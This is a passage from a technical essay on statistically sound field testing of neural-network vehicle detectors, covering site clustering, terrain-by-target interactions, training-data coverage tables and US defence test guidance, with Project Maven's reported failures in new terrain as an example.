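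$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 199\times0.14 \approx 29$$

Dividing 1,200 by 29 gives about 41, so the whole test provides as much information as 41 images from 41 different woods. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/41}$, or 0.062, about five times the first figure. The formula multiplies the correlation by 199 here, so even a correlation of 0.14 has a large effect. People probably overlook it because 0.14 seems harmless.

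A quicker method is to treat each site's rate as one observation and divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of sites, which gives nearly the same answer, $0.15/\sqrt{6} = 0.061$. It is also safer, because the design effect as calculated here assumes that images within a site are independent once the site's rate is known. That assumption is false if the 200 images come from four passes of a truck, but the six site rates already include any extra variation the passes cause.

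With only six sites, the 95 per cent margin is 2.57 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, so the rate is between 0.64 and 0.96, with an estimate of 0.80. Treating the images as independent would give a range of 0.78 to 0.82. If the requirement is 0.75, the detector would pass on the narrower range, but the wider range includes values below 0.75, so six sites are too few to tell whether it passes.

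Comparisons between terrains have the same problem. If the tester also has six desert sites with the same spread and an average of 0.70, the gap of 0.10 has a margin of about 0.20, so it could easily be due to which woods and deserts the tester picked. Treating the images as independent would give a margin of about 0.03, and the tester would confidently report that the detector is worse in deserts.

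### More sites or more images

For $k$ sites with $m$ images each, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)-\sigma_b^2}{km}}$$

Extra images at the same sites reduce only the second term, which is already just 3 per cent of the variance in the example. The table changes only the plan and keeps the detector and the spread between sites the same.

| Sites | Images per site | Total images | Standard error | Equivalent independent images |
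|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.062 | 41 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 0.061 | 43 |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 0.049 | 65 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.045 | 80 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 0.032 | 152 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 0.022 | 327 |

Taking ten times as many images at the same six sites barely helps. Using twelve sites with 20 images each works better than the original plan and needs a fifth as many images.

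New sites cost more than new images, of course, since somebody has to move the vehicles and the sensor. If a new site costs $c_s$ and an extra image costs $c_m$, the best number of images per site for a fixed budget is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_m}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If opening a site costs as much as 100 images, the best number of images per site is about 25. Two hundred images per site would be best only if opening a site cost as much as roughly 6,500 images.

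DOT&E's training material recommends measuring something continuous where possible, such as the range at which a sonar detects a mine instead of whether it does, because a continuous measure needs fewer runs. For a neural detector, the range at first detection would be a sensible choice. But it mainly reduces the noise within a site, so on its own it does little to make an average over six woods more precise.

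DOT&E also recommends fitting one statistical model to the data from all conditions instead of analysing each condition separately, and gives an example in which this narrows the margins of error by 25 to 50 per cent. The narrower margins are valid when the runs are independent, but entering 1,200 images as 1,200 runs would make them misleadingly narrow. The model needs a term for site because images from the same site are correlated.

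### Choosing the sites

This arithmetic assumes that the six sites are a random sample of the woodland where the detector will operate. To draw one, the tester could lay a grid over a map of that region, keep the squares marked as woodland, and pick among them at random. Often the only available woods are on military ranges. The tester can still sample those at random, but the result then applies only to woodland on ranges, and the report should state this. Picking sites for convenience is worse, because the developer probably collected training images at the places with good roads and an existing sensor mast.

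The tester could instead pick the sites least like the training data. This finds failures sooner, which is useful to a developer. But the average result over such sites doesn't predict performance in real operations, which will include ordinary woods too. It is also unclear how to measure a site's distance from the training data, because in the background-swap experiments, which scenes were hardest depended on the scale.

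A reasonable compromise is to sort the candidate woods into familiar ones, which supplied training images, and unfamiliar ones, then draw at random within each group. Suppose the three best sites in the example (0.94, 0.92 and 0.88) supplied training images. They average 0.91 and the other three average 0.69, so a forecast has to weight each group by how common it will be in use.

Six sites are weak evidence for that split. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six, so if familiarity made no difference, the three familiar sites would still rank highest one time in 20. Anyone with this result should test in more unfamiliar woods before quoting either figure.

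For this sorting, the developer's list of training sites should also give the month, the sensor and the number of images for each batch. A wood that supplied only summer images may be effectively new in winter. The tester should also record the detector version, since retraining can change which sites are new.

### Mean, spread and worst site

The mean is useful for planning across many woods, as when a staff officer estimates how many vehicles a fleet of drones will find over a summer. A platoon about to enter one wood needs to know how much the detection rate could vary from site to site. Based on the same six sites, the 95 per cent range for the rate at a single new woodland site is about 0.38 to the ceiling of 1.00. The spread between sites is also uncertain, since a measured standard deviation of 0.15 across six sites is compatible with a true value from about 0.09 to 0.37.

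A detector's result at its worst site depends on how many sites the tester visits. If detection rates across sites are roughly normally distributed around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the worst of six sites will be about 0.61 on average and the worst of 24 about 0.51. The same detector looks worse in a more thorough test, so a vendor judged on the worst site has a reason to want few sites.

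Reporting the share of sites that meet the requirement avoids this problem but requires many sites. If all six sites met the requirement, the tester could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 61 per cent of similar woods would. Showing at the same confidence that at least 90 per cent would takes 29 sites with no failures.

With so few sites, it makes most sense to print every site's rate next to the mean. The DOT&E material illustrates the danger of averages with three made-up data sets that have the same mean but very different distributions, and attributes the odd shape of one to a factor such as environment or target. In the woodland example, the analyst should go back to the notes on season, ground and nearby objects for the two sites at 0.68 and 0.56.

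### What official test documents require

DOT&E's 2013 material includes a table for deciding what to do with each factor. If a factor has a large effect and its levels are about equally common in operations, the tester varies them all. If one level dominates, for example by accounting for four fifths of expected operations, the tester fixes that level and only demonstrates the others. A unit that expects to fight mostly in desert would therefore test in desert and make a few demonstration runs in woodland. This could be a bad allocation for a trained detector, because terrain that is rare in operations may well be rare in the training images too, and the test would then have the fewest runs where the detector is weakest.

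Newer documents acknowledge that neural networks break some of the old assumptions. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, concludes that existing test procedures do not carry over directly to AI. It gives no general figure for how much testing is enough, because that depends on things like urgency, risk and users' needs.

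It does point out that users will judge an AI system against whatever they had before. This suggests testing the old system, or soldiers looking at the same images, at every site. If the soldiers also do badly at the 0.56 site, the wood is probably hard to see into. If they find nearly everything, the detector itself has a problem there.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in the input and depend in complex ways on their training data. These properties, together with rapid changes to the systems, make it harder to generalise from particular tests. One of the guidebook's remedies is to involve testers early in development. For terrain, this would let them reserve some woods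 for testing before the developer starts collecting images in all of them.

The most specific rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It concentrates on supervised learning, the kind of training from labelled examples that most detectors use, and excludes generative AI for now. Several of its requirements bear directly on sites:

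- The test agency must have access to the training data and the records that describe them.
- Test plans must describe how the training data relate to the test data, for example in where they came from and which operating conditions they cover.
- An independent test set, which the developer never sees, must contain both conditions like those in training and new ones.
- Testers must define what makes a test adequate. One suggested measure is how similar the test data are to the training data.

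A tester who wants a list of training sites can therefore cite an official requirement. However, the wording on independence is weak. The independent test set must have "no common instance" with the developer's data, and a random split of images from a single wood would meet that condition, since no image appears twice. The manual also sets no minimum number of sites. Twelve hundred images from one unusual wood might score well on a measure of difference from the training data, but they would still be evidence about only one wood. Whoever approves the test plan would have to require entirely new sites and specify how many.

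### Whether the documents still apply in late 2026

The evidence on their status is indirect. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the February 2025 guidebook and DoD Instruction 5000.98, the manual's parent policy. Its entries run to April 2026 and include nothing later on testing AI. But the log is incomplete, since it omits the guidebook on testing autonomous systems posted by the Department of Defense (2026), whose final text dates from September 2025. There is better evidence on the official directives site, which in July 2026 carried an instruction from the Department of War, the Pentagon's newer name for itself, still directing testers of another type of system to follow Instruction 5000.98.

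Programs may not follow the manual. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a Pentagon board can now waive requirements not set by statute, including those on testing. In October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that the department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. It also found staffing problems in the office that oversees responsible use of AI. A test team that depends on the training-site list would be wise to have it written into the contract.

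### Project Maven in the Philippines and in snow

Press reports on Project Maven suggest how far detection can fall in new terrain. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, much of it from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to "30 percent accuracy or lower" in the Philippines. In Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks, and also failed on objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. Scores rose again after the project collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain the algorithms, but this took time that an army may not have in the first days of a war.

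The figure for snow comes from early 2024. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, cites a Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. Manson also wrote the Bloomberg story, so her interview does not independently confirm the figure.

The figure is also hard to interpret. Neither account gives the number of images or sites, the confidence threshold or the false alarms, or makes clear whether "accuracy" means the share of tanks found. If the snow images came from one site, the site could explain part of the drop. If accuracy varied between sites with a standard deviation of 15 points, about one site in 40 would fall at least 30 points below the average even without snow. There is also no figure for how well soldiers recognized tanks in snow, and they may have done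 worse too, because snow on a tank hides it.

In the Philippines, the objects changed along with the background, so the drop can't be attributed to terrain alone. The reports are decent evidence that large field failures happen when a detector is moved to a new location, but they give little indication of how much of the loss is due to terrain.

### What a terrain level can support

Terrain still belongs in the test plan because commanders plan by it. An officer usually knows a week ahead that a unit will be in woodland, but probably doesn't know whether the developer's training images included larch. Naming the terrain also limits the claim to the terrain tested. If a detector has results only for "desert", someone planning to use it in the Philippines can see the gap without knowing anything about neural networks.

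Testing by the crude label would also have warned of the worst reported failures. Maven's algorithms reportedly broke down when moved from desert to green country and then to snow, all of which appear in an ordinary list of terrain and weather levels. Similarly, in the background swaps with vision-language models, changing the type of scene affected scores more than changing the scene within a type.

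The woodland example could support this statement: "In June and July, version 3 of the detector found 960 of 1,200 vehicles at six woodland sites drawn at random from the region's training ranges. Detection rates at individual sites ranged from 0.56 to 0.94. Three of the sites had supplied training images. The average rate for such woods in summer is probably between 0.64 and 0.96." A planner can use this to estimate average results across many of the region's woods in summer, or to see that more sites need testing before buying the detector. The statement doesn't cover winter, other regions or version 4.

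The best evidence about a particular wood is images from that wood. Images from the same site are correlated, so 200 of them are weak evidence about woodland in general but strong evidence about that site. Fifty separate vehicle passes would measure the local rate with a standard error of about 0.06, compared with an uncertainty of about 0.16 when predicting it from the six test sites. A unit already in position could make these passes with its own trucks, though enemy tanks may be harder to find.

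## Target type as a test factor, and its pairing with terrain

Every T-72 is a version of the same Soviet tank, but two vehicles with that label can look as different from each other as two woods do. A test plan that records only the target type leaves out most of these differences.

| What differs | What changes in the picture | Could a texture-reliant model treat it as a different object? |
|---|---|---|
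| Paint | Colour and pattern, but not the outline | Yes, this is the clearest case |
| Mud, dust or snow | The surface, and the edges of wheels and tracks | Yes |
| Nets and branches | The surface and the outline | Yes, and so could a model that relies on shape |
| Added armour | The outline, and rows of blocks that form a new pattern | Probably |
| Damage | The surface after a fire, and the shape if the turret is gone | Probably |
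| Individual vehicle | Dents, wear, markings, stowed equipment | Possibly, if it trained on only a few vehicles |
| Decoy | Imitates the surface, the shape or both | No, it may take the decoy for a real tank |

The last column is a prediction from experiments on everyday objects, so a tester would have to check it for each detector. Before the test starts, testers also need to decide how to score detections of damaged targets and decoys. If the users want to find threats, a box around a burnt-out tank is a false alarm. Decoys belong with the log piles and wrecks in the false-alarm runs.

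In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a detector trained on uncamouflaged vehicles scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage, 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage, 60.4 with netting and 54.1 with foliage. The researchers think multi-spectral camouflage lowered the score least because it leaves the vehicle's shape largely intact. The comparison is rough because they had multi-spectral photographs of only four of the seven vehicle types. Most of the photographs were also close-ups in which the vehicle was clearly visible, so the hard part was telling similar types apart. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a detector would miss a netted tank a kilometre away.

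A crew can change a vehicle's paint or covering within a day, so each should be a separate test factor. Photographing each vehicle on the day of the test and keeping the photo with the results is usually enough for mud, added armour and wear.

### Vehicles the model has not seen

A type label in a dataset can cover very few vehicles, as it does in the MSTAR radar pictures. According to the serial numbers that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list, the usual ten-type version contains 14 individual vehicles: three T-72s, three BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles and one of each other type. A result for "BTR-70" therefore comes from a single vehicle. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that each vehicle had the same configuration and position in the standard training and test pictures.

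The T-72s and BMP-2s allow a harder test, called the version-variant test. In a common form, the model trains on one T-72, one BMP-2, a BTR-60 and a T-62 tank, and the test adds the other two T-72s and two BMP-2s. MSTAR also has a separate public set of eight more T-72 variants, which *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) used. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still included a version-variant test.

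High accuracy on such a test can be misleading. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) trained a model on a T-72 and three lighter armoured vehicles, then tested it on five other versions of the T-72. A model that always answered "T-72" would score 100 per cent. The training set also had no other tank, so the model never had to tell a T-72 from a T-62, as it must in the common form.

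*Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) changed both the individual T-72 and the radar's depression angle (from 17° to 30°) in the same test, so it is unclear from the T-72 result which change reduced performance. The shared grass is also a problem, since a network could recognise an unfamiliar T-72 by the ground it stands on. Running the background-only control on the held-out vehicles would show whether this is possible.

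Individual vehicles nest within types as sites nest within terrains, so 500 passes by one T-72 are weak evidence about T-72s in general. Unlike sites, vehicles can move, so a tester can drive the same held-out tanks to every site, along with the tanks from the training pictures, to avoid mistaking the difficulty of a site for the difficulty of a vehicle.

### Two vehicles in two terrains

Suppose a developer photographed vehicle A only in woodland and vehicle B only in the desert. A tester then runs both vehicles in both terrains and gets these detection rates. (The numbers are invented.)

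| | Woodland | Desert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Vehicle B | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each terrain averages 0.75 and so does each vehicle. A tester who reports one rate per terrain and one per target type would conclude that neither factor matters. To see where the loss went, write the rate for vehicle $i$ in terrain $j$ as

$$p_{ij} = \mu + v_i + t_j + x_{ij}$$

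Here $\mu$ is the overall average of 0.75, $v_i$ is the effect of the vehicle, $t_j$ is the effect of the terrain, and $x_{ij}$ is the interaction, which is the remainder after the first three terms. Both vehicle effects and both terrain effects are zero. The interaction is +0.20 in the two trained pairings and −0.20 in the two reversed ones, which accounts for the entire 0.40 drop from a trained pairing to a reversed one.

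The developer's test would not reveal this, because a random split of the training images contains only the two trained pairings and so gives 0.95. A field test would also give 0.95 if it ran A on the woodland range and B on the desert range, which is cheap when the army keeps them there.

Real results will be less symmetrical, but missing pairs do cause interactions. Shaya's radar experiment tested a network on ten vehicle types at a steep angle. The network did worse when its training had included the other 30 types at that angle than when it had included none. The slides *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describe a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves. It had learned to detect snow instead, because its training pictures lacked combinations such as huskies in snow and wolves in town.

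### What a main-effects design cannot reveal

A design that estimates only main effects measures the average effect of each factor and assumes that the effects add up. The simplest version varies one factor at a time from a baseline. Starting with A in woodland (0.95), the tester changes the terrain and gets 0.55, then returns to woodland, changes the vehicle and gets 0.55 again. Each change lowered the rate by 0.40, so the additive prediction for B in the desert is 0.15, but the true rate is 0.95.

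In *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, Higdon (2001) criticised evaluations of target-recognition software for varying one factor at a time, which misses interactions between factors. He recommended testing combinations, such as camouflaged vehicles parked behind revetments (protective banks of earth). His data were simulated, so they illustrate the method but don't show how large such interactions are.

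More economical designs can go wrong in a way that is harder to notice. Add light as a third factor, with the levels day and night, and there are eight combinations. A tester who can afford only four might choose these:

| Vehicle | Terrain | Light | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woodland | Day | 0.95 |
| B | Desert | Day | 0.95 |
| A | Desert | Night | 0.55 |
| B | Woodland | Night | 0.55 |

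Every level appears twice, so the design can estimate all three main effects. But these four runs give the same number for the effect of light and for the interaction of vehicle and terrain, which statisticians call aliasing. Even if light makes no difference to this detector, the analyst will find 0.95 by day and 0.55 by night, and report that the detector is poor in the dark. The money for fixing it would then go to night images that the detector doesn't need.

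Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe conventional designs as able to separate all the main effects but only some of the interactions. The analyst chooses which interactions to separate, and for a trained detector these should include target by terrain. Designs that handle many factors in few runs do so by assuming that most interactions are small, but gaps in the training data are a good reason to expect the target-by-terrain interaction to be large.

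### Tabulating the training data

The problem in the example comes from pairs of target type and terrain that the developer never photographed, so the tester should begin by counting the training data for each pair. Each cell in the invented table below gives the number of training images, then the number of sites and the number of individual vehicles they came from.

| | Woodland | Desert | Snow | Town |
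|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 4,200 (9 sites, 5 vehicles) | 3,000 (1 site, 1 vehicle) | none | 850 (3 sites, 2 vehicles) |
| BMP-2 | 2,900 (7 sites, 4 vehicles) | 1,100 (4 sites, 3 vehicles) | none | none |
| Truck | 3,500 (10 sites, 12 vehicles) | 2,600 (6 sites, 8 vehicles) | 700 (2 sites, 3 vehicles) | 1,900 (8 sites, 10 vehicles) |

Three of the 12 cells are empty. The T-72 in the desert has 3,000 images, but they all show one tank at one site, so it belongs with the rare cells. The snow column contains only trucks, so the detector may have learned that a vehicle in snow is a truck. The tester should therefore check whether the detector draws a box around a T-72 in snow and which label it assigns.

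A single number can summarise the gaps. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing data sets by the combinations they contain, and Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested whether this predicts errors. If $O$ is the set of pairs that users expect to meet and $S$ the set of pairs in the training data, the uncovered share is

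$$\frac{|O \setminus S|}{|O|}$$

The numerator counts the pairs in $O$ that are missing from $S$. If users expect all 12 pairs in the table, the share is 3/12, or 0.25. A value of 0 means only that training included at least one image of each expected pair.

Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on handwritten digits rotated by various angles. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether it had a closed loop, how much ink it had, and its position on a map that another network had learned from the images. At 45 degrees, accuracy was 0.49 on images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training and 0.18 on images with at least one new pair. At 15 degrees, the figures were 0.96 and 0.81.

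Images with new pairs were harder, but accuracy on the covered images also fell, from 0.99 on upright digits to 0.49, so a full pairing table does not guarantee good accuracy. The result also depended on the choice of factors. When the researchers left out the learned map, coverage no longer correlated with error, because the other factors barely changed with rotation. A table of types against "woodland" and "desert" could fail in the same way if the detector's errors depend on snow depth or paint.

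Experiments on aerial and satellite images give some help in choosing test factors. Lanus, Lee and Freeman systematically left conditions out of training on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft. Biome and hour of day had statistically significant effects on precision and recall, but the camera's viewing angle did not. They also describe a detector trained on images from Southern California that did worse in the north of the state, while one trained in the north did not do worse in the south. The northern images contained 98 per cent of the southern combinations of conditions, while the southern images contained only 88 per cent of the northern ones. This fits the theory that detectors do worse on combinations missing from their training, but with only two regions the match could easily be luck.

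### From empty cells to live runs

An empty cell is a reason to test the detector on that pairing, but it doesn't prove that the detector will fail there. A detector trained on T-72s in nine woods and trucks in two snowfields may still detect a T-72 in snow. Cheap digital tests can sort the gaps before any field test. The tester can run a background swap with its control pictures for T-72s in snow, and a restyling test with its zero-strength run for a paint scheme missing from the training data.

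Image generators could fill other cells, such as netted vehicles, but they introduce errors. The TNO researchers who ran the camouflage experiment used them to add nets and branches to training photographs, then removed faulty images, some of which showed an enlarged gun barrel or none at all. In a test set, a detector could miss a tank only because the generator had left off its barrel. Multi-spectral camouflage looked unconvincing until the researchers had tuned the generator on 14 pairs of pictures of vehicles with and without it.

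The tester should also run the screen on a few well-filled cells that have real results. If the detector finds 93 per cent of real T-72s in woodland and 91 per cent of pasted ones, the screen is believable for that target. If it finds only 70 per cent of the pasted ones, a low screen score in snow means little, and the tester should mark the snow cell doubtful.

Live runs then cover the cells that failed the screen or gave a doubtful result. For example, ten target types and four terrains make 40 cells. With six sites per terrain, testing every cell would take 240 visits, where a visit is one type at one site. Suppose 26 cells are well filled and 14 are empty or rare. If six of the 14 pass the screen, five fail and three are doubtful, eight cells need live runs, which take 48 visits.

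The 32 remaining pairs still need some checking, because a pair can pass a digital test and fail in the field. The tester could pick eight of them at random, which brings the total to 96 visits. If all eight do well, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that no more than eight of the 32 are bad. A commander who needs stronger assurance would need more visits. The test report should also give results for the random pairs separately from those for the pairs chosen because they failed, since an average over the latter will be lower than the detector's average in use.

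In every live cell, some of the vehicles and some of the sites should be new to the model. It helps to report four rates:

- training vehicles at training sites
- training vehicles at new sites
- new vehicles at training sites
- new vehicles at new sites

If new vehicles appear only at new sites, the tester can't tell whether a detector has memorised its five training tanks or its nine training woods, and the two faults need different fixes. In an empty cell, such as T-72s in snow, the familiar vehicles are tanks the developer photographed on other terrain. When an army has only two T-72s, the tester should reserve one before the developer starts taking pictures, and state in the report that the result is based on one tank.

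### When the developer will not share the training data

The pairing table requires the training data but not the model. Cody and colleagues had in mind buyers such as governments, who may not be able to look inside a model they have bought. A tester of a finished detector often has the model but not its training data. Pentagon testers can cite DoD Manual 5000.101, which requires access to that data. Others can ask the developer for the table instead of the images. The developer might agree, because the table reveals little besides the size and spread of the collection.

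If the developer refuses even that, any pair of target and terrain could be missing from the training data, so the screen has to cover the whole grid. Lanus, Lee and Freeman list guessing the training data as one use for this kind of probing. A grid like the one for vehicles A and B would strongly suggest which vehicle had been photographed in which terrain. A single low score is more ambiguous, because some pairs, such as a white truck in snow, are hard for anyone to see. Showing soldiers the same images would help to separate those pairs from ones missing from the training data.

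Another approach is to group the errors and look for what they share. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to turn each test image into a list of numbers, then subtracted the average list for its vehicle type, so that the remainder mostly described the surroundings. They grouped the images by these remainders, and a second model described each group in a few words. On pictures of dogs, the method found faults that the researchers had added on purpose. On military vehicles, it grouped images by their surroundings, but the descriptions overlapped, and the researchers don't consider it ready to run without people.

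Their military test set also shows how much accuracy can vary between videos. A classifier correctly identified 81 and 88 per cent of vehicles in two videos from Ukraine and 45 per cent in a third. When a group of images is chosen because it contains many errors, some of those errors will be due to chance, so the tester needs fresh images of the same kind before attributing the errors to the snow or the trees.

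Freeman and Kerr (2023) note in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* that when nobody can list useful conditions, a network can learn factors from the images. Coverage is then easy to compute but hard to act on, because a tester can't send a truck to "region 14" of a learned map until somebody has looked at the images there and worked out what they have in common.

### When there are too many pairs

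Software testers commonly shrink large test grids by covering every pair of levels instead of every combination. Four factors with three levels each make 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen runs include every pair once. This works when a fault appears every time its trigger does. A model with a detection rate of 0.55 finds the vehicle in more than half of single runs, so one run per pair will often miss the problem. Cody and colleagues caution that testing a combination once may not be enough for a learned model. The nine-run plan is better suited to digital screening, where each run can include several hundred images.

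In a field test, it is safer to limit other factors than the pairing of target and terrain. The tester can fix altitude and time of day, and fully cross target with terrain for the pairs that matter most. The result then applies only to one altitude in daylight. Similar target types can share a row of the test matrix if the detector gives them the same label, but the tester should still record which vehicle was used.

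Stopping early also saves runs. The Freeman and Kerr report on middle-tier acquisition uses the Stryker armoured vehicle to show how testers can check partway through a test whether they already have enough data. Suppose the requirement is a detection rate of 0.75 and the detector finds the vehicle in only three of the first 12 passes. If the true rate were 0.75 and the passes were independent, three or fewer detections would occur in about one test in 2,500, so the tester can stop and move the vehicles to the next pair of target type and terrain. The 12 passes should come from several sites, because a single wood may be unusually hard for the detector. The tester should also set the stopping rule before the test begins.

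Some pairs will remain untested, and the test report should leave those cells blank. Filling them with the average of the tested cells in the same row and column would ignore any interaction between target type and terrain. In the example with vehicles A and B, a tester who had skipped B in woodland would write 0.95 in a cell where the actual detection rate is 0.55.
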